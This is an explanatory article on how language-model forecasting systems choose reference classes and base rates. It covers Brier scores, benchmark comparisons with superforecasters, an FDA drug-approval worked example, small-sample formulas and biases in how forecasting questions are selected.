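# How language-model forecasters choose reference classes, and when base rates mislead

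## What reference classes and base rates are, and how language models forecast

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of giving probabilities for events whose outcome nobody yet knows, such as elections, court rulings or changes in interest rates. Many forecasters begin by asking how often similar events happened in the past. For example, if an imaginary central bank cut its main interest rate at 8 of its last 40 meetings, that record alone gives a probability of 8/40, or 20%, that it will cut at next month's meeting. But if the bank's governor told parliament on Monday that the board would cut unless inflation jumped before the meeting, a forecaster who relies on that statement might answer 90%.

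The 40 past meetings form a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened, here 20%. The governor's statement is *case-specific evidence*, a fact about this meeting that the reference class as a whole does not share. A forecaster who answers 20% is taking the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar cases, while one who answers 90% is taking the *inside view*, forecasting from the details and causes of the case itself.

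In the late 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out, from "singular" information, about the case itself. They argued that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect the record of comparable projects, and so underestimate how long it will take. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called focusing on the details of the case the "inside view" and looking at comparable cases the "outside view".

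In practice the views overlap. The 90% rests on an assumption about how often governors who make such statements follow through, which is also a frequency, but from a smaller and messier class. The 20% also depends on a judgment about which meetings to count, since using only the last ten might have given a different number.

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built on them were about as accurate as top human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. It is still unclear whether their remaining errors come from badly chosen reference classes, miscounted rates, facts that the search missed, or facts that the model found but weighed wrongly.

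### The parts of a language-model forecaster

A language-model forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure around it. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) require a prediction that someone can later score against the outcome, which excludes a chatbot's general commentary on the markets. Their definition ranges from a model that answers a single prompt to an agent that searches, reads, and searches again based on what it read.

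A forecast starts with a question and its resolution rule, which states how the answer will be decided and from what source. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that has run tournaments for AI bots since 2024, asked in spring 2026 for the average US price of regular gasoline in April. It settled the answer at $4.103 using figures from eia.gov, the US government's energy statistics site. A useful base rate has to count the event that the resolution rule specifies. For example, Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would file an initial S-1, the registration statement for a stock-market listing, before March 15, 2026. The share of much-discussed companies that eventually go public is a poor guide to whether one of them will file that form before a particular date.

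A model also draws on what it learned in training, which includes much of the history that base rates come from but nothing after the training text ends. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of this cutoff in *Forecast-Dojo*, where they had 12 models forecast the same events at several successive dates. The forecasts improved as events unfolded when the models had research tools, but not when they lacked them.

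Search provides the rest of the information. The agents in Forecast-Dojo can query a news archive, open the full text of an article, and run Python code, for instance to count past cases and compute a rate. They can therefore find evidence for both views, such as the list of past meetings and Monday's statement to parliament.

Then the model reasons from this material to a number. Metaculus runs its own bots on a fixed prompt of about 30 lines. The bots must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, then give a probability on the last line. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is a rough outside view, because it pulls the forecast towards what usually happens, though the model doesn't have to name a reference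 class or count anything.

Most systems draw on more than one forecast. Metaculus's bots forecast five times and submit an aggregate. The startup Cassi's system breaks the question into sub-questions, retrieves and filters recent material, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning and issue the final forecast. A developer can also correct the output. If events that a system gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, the developer can change each new 90% forecast to 80% before submitting it.

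### Brier scores, calibration and backtests

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the central bank cuts, the 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the 90% forecast scores 0.01. If the bank does not cut, they score 0.04 and 0.81. On average the 90% forecast scores better only if the true chance of a cut is above 55%, so what the governor said has to be strong evidence to justify abandoning the historical record for it.

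A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, whatever happens. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who knew only that and answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22.

Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that tests human and AI forecasters, has reported accuracy on a scale that is easier to interpret, the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A constant 50% forecast scores 50 and a perfect one 100, but the index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports a Brier score of 0.103 for the best AI systems of the time, which gives an index of 67.9. Superforecasters, people who were consistently among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.086,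 which gives an index of 70.6.

The Brier score is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting exactly what they believe. The index is not, although Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that it was. On a single question, someone who believes the probability is 70% can expect 58 index points for answering 70% and 70 points for answering 100%. After a reader pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and published an addendum explaining why its rankings stand.

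Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Someone who had forecast a 20% chance of a cut before each of the bank's 40 meetings would be perfectly calibrated, because 8 cuts followed, and would have a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a second forecaster followed the news and gave 70% to ten of the meetings, seven of which brought a cut, and about 3% to the other thirty, one of which did. This forecaster is also calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.077. On the Brier Index, the first forecaster scores 60 and the second 72. A good base rate is enough for calibration, but the additional 12 points come from telling the meetings apart, which requires case-specific evidence.

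Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, split a forecaster's loss into two parts. Suppose the articles a search found support a forecast of 60%, while everything public at the time would have supported 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. Reporting 60% then worsens the Brier score by (0.2)² = 0.04 on average, compared with a forecaster who had read everything. They call this difference the information gap. It comes from a *retrieval gap*, which is relevant public information that the search did not find, open or keep. If the model reports 50% when its evidence supports 60%, its score worsens by another (0.1)² = 0.01, the reporting gap. The outcome alone does not show whether the retrieval or the reporting went wrong.

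Outcomes also take months to arrive, so researchers often run a backtest: a test on past questions in which the model may see only what appeared before the forecast date. Forecast-Dojo is an environment for such tests, with 1,568 finished events from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. The number of forecast dates for each event is roughly the square root of the days available, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10, so an event with 36 usable days gets 6 dates. At each one the search returns only articles dated that day or earlier. Tools lowered the Brier score of all 12 models, yet every model trailed the market's own historical prices, with 0.546 for the best model and 0.498 for the market. (Those scores add up the errors over all the options of a question, so they are not comparable with the 0.086 and 0.103 above.)

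Backtests are vulnerable to leakage. Xu and colleagues distinguish *feature leakage*, where the inputs contain information from after the forecast date, from *parametric leakage*, where the training text already contained the outcome. If the answer had leaked on one question in six, and the model scored a perfect 0 on those, a Brier score of 0.103 would fall to 0.086. That difference equals the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in March 2026. For this reason, Metaculus has declined to treat backtests as conclusive evidence that a bot equals top humans. Questions that were still open when everyone forecast provide better evidence.

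### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus's tournament series, now named FutureEval, collects evidence of that kind. Ten "Pros", whom Metaculus picked for their record on the platform, answer a sample of the bots' questions. The ten bots with the best results on other questions form a team, whose forecast on yes-or-no questions is the median of its members' forecasts. On each question the bot team scores 100 × ln(its probability for what happened ÷ the Pro team's probability for what happened), so a negative score means the Pros did better.

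| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure. Because the score is a logarithm, −20.03 means that where the Pros put 50% on what happened, the bots typically put about 41%. At −0.26, the bots would have put 49.9%. A score of −0.26 does not establish a tie, because the spring interval was more than seven points wide on 99 questions, and a season of that size cannot rule out a real gap of two or three points in either direction.

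The average also hides differences between questions and between forecasters. Metaculus reports that in spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and led on numeric ones (+3.47), though the samples were small. In summer, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Pooling has limits, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

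The procedure around the model has come to matter more. A bot that Metaculus ran on its plain prompt placed second of 96 in Q2 2025, but the best such bot placed 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

The other ongoing comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ForecastBench*, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model (p < 0.001). In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that Cassi's system led the AI entries. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as was the accuracy of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16).

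Half of ForecastBench consists of "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic and conflict statistics. The institute notes that language models may have an edge on these because the task is largely to look up data and establish base rates. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, where Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues more broadly that speed lets an AI ground nearly every part of a forecast in explicit base rates, where a person would have to rely on judgment. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

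### What the comparisons leave out

ForecastBench's human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and a statistical adjustment extends their score to newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this doesn't test superforecasters as they normally work, in teams and with frequent updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

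Market questions also come with a strong hint, the source market's price ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting this price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. In August 2026, superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions and Cassi scored 76.6, both better than the price alone. However, 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market. The institute's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were, still lower than if they had copied it.

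Forecasting systems can mistakenly treat market prices as base rates. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, and the system listed market trackers as its "outside view". A market price is not an outside view, because traders have already worked the latest news into it. A forecaster who starts from the price and then adjusts for the same news counts that news twice.

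Both benchmarks ask questions with clear resolution rules and mostly short horizons. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top humans on such questions and asks how far this skill extends. It may not extend to conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if one party wins the election. The Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and the experts Alexander spoke to still placed AI below top superforecasters. Forecasting AI progress may also be difficult, for both humans and AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts as a miss. One miss proves little, since 5% events do happen. But Alexander reports that forecasts of AI have underestimated its progress every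 year, and using a base rate from a period of slower progress would produce errors in that direction.

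## Choosing the reference class

Suppose a company has asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new lung cancer drug. The FDA has given the application priority review, a faster track for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition, and aims to decide by April 30. The forecasting question is whether the FDA will approve the drug by that date.

Several published rates for drug approval are each right for the cases they cover, but they cover different cases and count different outcomes as success. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), from Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, puts the chance of approval at 6.7% for a drug entering its first human trials and 91.8% for one whose maker has submitted an application. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives 76% for recent priority applications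 and 68% for standard ones. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* gives 85% for the novel drugs of 2025.

### One case, many classes

In 1876 the logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of Englishmen aged fifty and to the class of people with tuberculosis, and the two have very different death rates. Venn pointed out that any person or event has indefinitely many properties, and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

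That advice works best when one class lies inside another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the harder situation, in which two classes both contain the case, neither lies inside the other, and the event happens at different rates in them. They borrow an example about Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former scout, and nobody else at the rodeo was both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he counts as an attendee, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

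(The head counts happen to settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both, and only Alfred is both. The three percentages alone do not reveal this, which is a good reason to look for the counts behind a published rate.)

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that versions of the problem arise for the other main interpretations of probability, as well as for the one that defines it as a frequency. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, and that share depends on how one divides the possibilities into cases. Those who take a probability to be the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome must say which set-up they mean, such as the FDA reviewing a drug or the FDA reviewing a cancer drug from a company that has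 never had one approved. Those who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can escape the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek objects that such a theory gives no guidance about what to believe. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain it.

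No rule of logic determines the reference class. A forecaster has to judge which features of the case affect the outcome, then find out whether anyone has counted cases that share them.

### Broad and narrow classes

Kahneman and Tversky proposed correcting forecasts with the record of similar cases but, according to *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021), offered no guideline for choosing those cases beyond similarity. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends a reference class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable". These aims conflict because each feature a forecaster adds to the definition makes the remaining cases more alike but leaves fewer of them.

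In fiscal year 2024, FDA accepted 129 new applications for review, 49 with priority status and 80 standard. By its preliminary count, it approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones at their first review. With so few applications, chance alone would often produce a gap of about 8 points. For fiscal years 2016 to 2024, the average approval rates, weighted by the number of applications each year, were about 78% for 515 priority applications and 60% for 840 standard ones. That 18-point gap is far too large to be chance, so the definition of the reference class should include priority status.

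But nine years may also be too broad because the rate for standard applications rose to 68% in 2024, after staying between 50% and 56% in the previous four years. FDA may have become more lenient, companies may have submitted better applications, or 2024 may just have been a good year. The 2024 figure is also incomplete, since FDA could still approve some of that year's standard applications at first review. Priority rates also varied, from 69% for 2021 to 89% for 2018, without an obvious trend.

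At the other extreme, the forecaster could count only priority lung cancer drugs from companies with no approved product. Perhaps five such cases exist. If their true approval rate were 70%, a set of five would still contain two approvals or fewer about one time in six, and the forecaster would then estimate the rate at 40% or lower. Some formulas reduce this kind of error, but they cannot make up for the missing cases.

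A scheme with many narrow reference classes can look more rigorous than it is. The 2021 paper on sales growth describes an earlier scheme that sorted companies into 11 size ranges over five time horizons, making 55 reference classes. Its designers gave no theoretical reason for the divisions and did not test whether they improved forecasts.

### Working through the drug question

Choosing a reference class starts with the question's resolution rule. When FDA turns an application down, it sends a *complete response letter* listing the problems. The company can fix them and apply again, but that starts a new review cycle and usually takes many months. A drug that FDA rejects in April and approves in December therefore counts as No for this question, but as a success in Citeline's 91.8%.

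Next, the forecaster defines what counts as one case. Citeline counts programmes, each pairing a drug with a disease, so a drug under study for two cancers appears twice. FDA counts applications. Here the natural unit is an application going through its first review. If the company were reapplying after a rejection, neither FDA rate would fit, and the forecaster would need data on resubmissions.

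With that settled, the candidate classes can go side by side. The first three rows use Citeline's data and the rest use FDA's.

| Class | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering first human trials, 2014–23 | approval at any time | 6.7% |
| Drugs entering Phase III, the last stage of trials, 2014–23 | approval at any time | about 50% |
| Submitted applications, 2014–23 | approval at any time | 91.8% |
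| Applications from fiscal years 2016–24 | approval at first review | about 67% |
| Priority applications from fiscal years 2016–24 | approval at first review | about 78% |
| Priority applications from fiscal year 2024 | approval at first review | 76% |

The rate rises over the first three rows because each stage removes drugs that fail. The fourth row is lower than the third because its definition of success is stricter. Moving from 91.8% to 67% makes far more difference than any choice among the classes below it.

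The forecaster then checks how cases got into each class. The 85% from FDA, which the table leaves out, is the share of the 46 novel drugs approved in 2025 that passed at their first review (39 drugs). The imaginary drug is also novel, while the other FDA rates include new versions of old medicines. But all 46 drugs won approval, so the class contains no drug that FDA turned down for good. Suppose that of 100 applications, FDA approves 70 at first review, 20 later, and 10 never. The first-review rate is 70% among applications and 70/90, or 78%, among approved drugs.

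The 85% is still useful when combined with Citeline's 91.8%. Citeline's figure estimates the chance of approval at any time, and FDA's 85% estimates the chance that an approved drug passed the first time. Multiplying them gives 78%, the same as the rate for priority applications. This is only a rough check, because the two figures cover different years and count in different units.

A forecaster who assembles a class from news reports faces a similar problem. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, reported that in November 2026 FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics, and a week later rejected a treatment from Capricor Therapeutics. Someone who built a class from that month's headlines would have two rejections in two cases. Missing rejection letters could instead bias the class toward approvals. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review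 program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported on November 12 that FDA seemed to have stopped publishing these letters. If so, rejections that companies keep quiet about will be harder to find than approvals, which companies advertise.

The priority applications of 2016 to 2024 are the best of these classes because they match the question on the outcome, share the feature that made a large difference, and number 515. Their first-review approval rate of 78% needs a small reduction because the question has a deadline. FDA met its target date for 44 of the 46 novel drugs it approved in 2025, and if about 4% of first-review approvals come late, the rate falls to about 75%. FDA can also extend a target date by three months. If it moved the April 30 date to July 30, a drug approved on July 30 would be on time by FDA's count but too late for the question. A reasonable starting point is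 therefore 75% or slightly less.

If the company's main trial, like Summit's, did not at first show that patients lived longer, the forecaster could narrow the class further to cancer drugs submitted without a survival benefit. Gardner (2026) reported in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that FDA refused to overlook this failure. But the class must include all such drugs, including those that FDA approved. Of the 46 novel drugs FDA approved in 2025, 11 received accelerated approval, which accepts indirect signs of benefit such as a laboratory measure. Even within this class, a trial that measured survival and found no gain is a worse sign than a trial that ended too early to tell.

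Alternatively, the forecaster can keep the 75% and treat the weak survival result as evidence about the case. Either approach is legitimate, but doing both would count the survival result twice.

### Several weak classes or one good one

In the drug example, one class clearly fits better than the rest, but often two imperfect classes overlap, as they did for Alfred. If a count of companies applying for their first approval gave a first-review rate of 55%, and nobody had counted first-time applicants with priority review, the forecaster would have 78% from one class and 55% from the other.

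Many experienced forecasters would use both base rates, because averaging them gives a better expected Brier score than guessing which one is right. Suppose the right rate for this drug is either 55% or 78%, and the forecaster can't tell which. Picking the wrong one worsens the expected score by (0.23)² = 0.053 and picking the right one adds no penalty, so a guess adds a penalty of about 0.026 on average. Answering halfway, 66.5%, adds (0.115)² = 0.013 whichever rate is right, which is half as much.

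The gain from averaging depends on the classes being plausible and different. Adding the 6.7% for drugs entering human trials would lower the average of the three to 47%, which is worse than using either of the other two alone. The rates for priority applications in 2023, in 2024 and in all nine years together are nearly the same information, so they shouldn't be counted three times. Weighting classes by how well they fit therefore usually makes more sense than a plain average, and sometimes one class should get nearly all the weight.

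An average also always lies between the rates. That is reasonable when one feature raises the chance and the other lowers it, as with priority review and a first-time applicant. But if two features each raise the chance above the general rate of 67%, a drug with both probably has a better chance than either class's rate, so an average will be too low.

When nobody has published a rate, people can still reason from a few comparable cases. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* describes a procedure for this. Experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the situation, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so that the experts do not adjust the result to fit their impressions.

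In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts forecasting without help were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

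The result supports collecting several analogies, but it doesn't show how much having more than one helps. Experts who can recall two analogies and have lived through one of them probably know more about conflicts, and might have done better by any method. The study also covered only eight conflicts. The rule for turning analogies into a forecast matters too. Suppose four past drug reviews have similarity ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the first ended in rejection and the others in approval. An administrator who follows the closest analogy predicts rejection, while one who weights by similarity gets 14/22, or a 64% chance of approval.

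A forecaster who makes many forecasts can also use outcomes to choose between classes. Roth and Tolbert call a set of forecasts consistent with a class if its average over the class is within a small margin of the event's actual rate in that class. For example, one forecaster might give 71% to each of the 129 applications of fiscal year 2024, while another gives 90% to 68 of them and 50% to the other 61. Both sets of forecasts average 71%, which matches the overall rate, yet the forecasters disagree about every application.

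Roth and Tolbert propose treating the cases on which the two forecasters disagree as a new reference class. Among the 68 applications that the second forecaster rated at 90%, about 48 approvals would support the first forecaster and about 61 would support the second. A number in between would show that both need correcting. Any count would expose an error in at least one of them, so two forecasters cannot keep disagreeing widely on many cases and remain equally well supported. The method does not help with a single question, such as whether one drug will win approval, because one outcome cannot distinguish 71% from 90%. It suits a language model better than a person because the model can answer thousands of questions, but enough of those questions must be similar and have resolved.

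### What language models do

Researchers' instructions to forecasting agents cover part of this procedure. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues set out six steps. The agent must first read the resolution criteria exactly, because a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however sound the reasoning. In the second step, "Set the outside view first", the agent must "establish the base rate or typical outcome split for the relevant reference class" before considering the specifics, and anchor its first estimate there. Ye and colleagues include this step to keep a vivid but untypical story from dominating.

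The wording implies that there is one relevant class and that the agent will recognise it. The steps don't include listing alternatives, defining what counts as one trial, or checking how cases entered the class. Their order is also a problem, because an agent that follows them literally sets its base rate from memory before it gathers evidence in the third step. For the drug question, it might well remember that about 90% of submitted applications succeed and start from there.

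A later step does tell the agent to compute base rates from historical counts, using only numbers it found in its research, so a careful agent can replace the remembered figure. *AlphaBet* (Ye et al.) trains a model in the same search-and-compute loop. The reward combines the forecast's Brier score with checks on its format. It does not depend on which reference class the model chose, or on whether it chose one, so training can improve that choice only indirectly.

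One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to the procedure above. The model must come up with different reference classes and estimate the probability for each before looking at the details of the question. It then combines the estimates, weighting each by how informative it is about the case. The model can estimate the rates without counting anything. Such an instruction may not improve accuracy, but it does make the model show which classes it considered.

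Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of a system from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company. A group of philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and the system was asked how likely the rate of colds in the US was to fall by half by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its summary described four conditions that must all hold: someone must overcome the variety of more than 200 cold-causing viruses, get products through trials and approval in time, persuade people to use them against a mild illness, and measure the result in a country without routine surveillance of colds.

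This is mostly an inside view. The closest thing to a reference class in the summary is the remark that 50 years of efforts to make a vaccine had failed, with no count of attempts or rate. Obvious candidates would have been past campaigns to halve a common infection within 15 years, or health projects that announced a similarly ambitious target. The system may have considered such classes and left them out of its summary. Other forecasters gave similar answers, with 8.8% from a second AI system, from Preseen, and 5–10% from a human superforecaster. Their agreement doesn't show whether any of them used a base rate, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040.

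There is little evidence beyond prompts and examples like this one. No published study seems to record which reference classes models name in their rationales, how often they name more than one, or whether the rates they give match the cited source. Such a study could use Forecast-Dojo, which can save every message and tool call that leads to a forecast. Rationales would still be imperfect evidence, because a model can mention a class that had no effect on its forecast or rely on one it never mentions.

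### Signs of a bad choice

A common mistake is to match the class by topic. Someone who searches for the success rate of new drugs will soon find a figure like Citeline's 6.7%, which is far too low for a drug already under review because most of the drugs in that class still had to get through trials that this one has completed. A useful check is whether each past case, at the point corresponding to the forecast date, could have resolved Yes in the same way and in about the same time.

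A reference class can also be based on an easily seen feature when a more informative one is available. Roth and Tolbert recount an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so she apparently inferred his role from his race. Even an accurate base rate for race alone would have led to the wrong answer, because it ignored the fact that every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not.

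It is harder to spot a class that the forecaster chose to fit an answer. A forecaster who expects approval can cite the 91.8% rate for submitted applications, while one who doubts it can cite the 67% rate for first reviews, and both figures have respectable sources. One warning sign is a class with odd boundaries. For example, priority applications from fiscal years 2017 and 2018 had first-review approval rates of 85% and 89%, and a forecaster who used only those two years would need to explain why. Another warning sign is a class that appears in the rationale only after the argument has reached its conclusion. The order in Forecast-Dojo's instructions helps here, because an agent that commits to a class before reading the news cannot choose it to match the news. The agent could keep that advantage and avoid relying on memory by searching for historical counts before reading about the case.

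Finally, a rationale may give a single base rate without alternatives. A reader who sees only "The base rate is 76%" can't tell whether other sensible classes would have given 70% or 20%. For the drug, the published classes that count the right outcome give base rates from 67% to 78%, so the choice among them changes the forecast by at most 11 points. For the colds question, the base rates for vaccine projects and public health campaigns might differ several-fold, and a forecaster who reported only one would hide most of the uncertainty.

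## Turning past cases into a probability

A forecaster can use the rate from a large reference class with little adjustment. In the drug example, about 78% of the 515 priority applications won approval at first review, and one more rejection would hardly change that figure. Rates from small classes need more care. If a parliament has held 12 votes of no confidence and the government has survived every one, the share of defeats is 0/12, but a forecast of 0% would mean that no government there could ever lose such a vote.

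### Small counts

The usual remedy is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. If an event happened in k of n past cases, the rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one. For 0 defeats in 12 votes, that is 1/14, or about 7%. For the central bank's 8 cuts in 40 meetings, it is 9/42, or 21%, which is close to the plain share of 20%.

Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had seen two extra cases, one Yes and one No. It follows from assuming that, before any cases came in, every rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely. Forecasters usually know more than that, because they know the rate in some broader class. A more general formula uses this knowledge:

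(k + s × m)/(n + s)

Here m is the rate in the broader class, and s is the number of extra cases that rate counts as. Statisticians call this a *beta prior*, after the curve that describes the forecaster's beliefs about the unknown rate. Laplace's rule is the version with m = 50% and s = 2.

If two of the five priority lung cancer drugs from companies with no approved product won FDA approval at first review, the raw share would be 40%, compared with 78% for the broader class. If the rates of such narrow classes typically differ from the broad rate by about 10 points, the right s is m(1 − m)/0.1² − 1, or about 16. The forecast is then (2 + 16 × 0.78)/(5 + 16), or 69%. With 20 approvals out of 50, the same formula gives 49%, because the narrow class now has enough cases to outweigh the broad one.

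Choosing s is a judgment, and it strongly affects the probability when there are few cases. For the five drugs, an s of 2 gives 51% and an s of 50 gives 75%.

### Changing the time window

Past rates often cover a different span of time from the question. Suppose an event happens in 20% of years and the question asks about the next three months. If the event has the same chance q in every quarter in which it has not yet happened, an assumption called a *constant hazard*, the chance of a year without it is (1 − q)⁴. Setting this equal to 80% gives q = 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or 5.4%. Dividing 20% by four gives 5%, which is slightly too low.

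The difference is larger for likely events. A rate of 90% a year converts to 44% a quarter, while dividing by 4 gives 22.5%. A rate of 10% a month converts to 72% a year, while multiplying by 12 gives an impossible 120%.

A constant hazard suits events that can come at any time, such as a minister's resignation, but not events with a timetable. The FDA usually decides close to its target date, and a central bank changes its rate at scheduled meetings. If two meetings fall before the deadline and each has an independent 20% chance of a cut, the chance of at least one cut is 36%. If no meeting falls before the deadline, the chance is close to zero, however often the bank cuts in a typical year.

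The hazard also falls over time when a class mixes cases with different hazards. Suppose half of the companies that announce a stock-market listing have a 40% chance of completing it in each quarter, and the other half never will. In the first quarter, 20% of all the companies list. After a year, most of the first group have listed, and only about 5% of the companies still waiting will list in the next quarter. A forecaster who applies the 20% rate to a company that announced its plans a year ago will overestimate its chance by a factor of about four. A better reference class is companies that had already waited a year.

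The unit of time also affects the probability that Laplace's rule gives, especially when the record is short. After one year without an event, the rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the next year if the forecaster counts one year, and 48% if the forecaster counts twelve months and applies the rule month by month. After twelve years without an event, the two methods give 7.1% and 7.6%.

### Questions are not a random draw

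People tend to ask about an event when something has made it look possible. Imagine 100 countries with an average coup risk of 2% a year. The risk is 12% in the ten that have recently had unrest and 0.9% in the other ninety. Question writers will mostly ask about the ten. The 2% average is correct across all 100 countries, but it is only one-sixth of the risk in those ten.

Backtests distort the sample in other ways, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Some researchers generate past questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One dataset built this way included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimated, in what they admit is a subjective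 judgment, that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way. Even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy.

A second distortion comes from keeping only the questions that have already resolved. Suppose a platform opened 100 questions at the start of 2024, each asking whether an event will happen before 2030, and the events are unrelated and each have a 5% chance per year. By the end of 2026, about 14 questions have resolved Yes and none can have resolved No, because the deadline hasn't passed. A backtest that uses only the resolved questions has a Yes rate of 100%, although only about 26 of the 100 events will happen by the deadline. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark had resolved early in this way.

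The share of questions that resolve Yes also varies by platform. In a sample of ForecastBench questions from late 2025 that Murphy (2026) used in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the share was 11% for Polymarket, 15% for Metaculus, 18% for the prediction market Manifold and 0% for the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The share for a single platform can also vary. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a figure of about 30% for Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

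A low share of Yes resolutions is consistent with the coup example. Questions about unrest concern countries with six times the average risk, and 88% of those questions still resolve No.

A model that trains on resolved platform questions can therefore improve its average score by leaning towards No, whatever a question is about. This makes its forecasts worse when a user asks about something that usually happens, such as approval of a priority drug. One way to detect the problem is to ask each question in both directions, such as whether the FDA will approve the drug by April 30 and whether April 30 will pass without an approval. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so a total of 80% means the model is leaning towards No regardless of the event.

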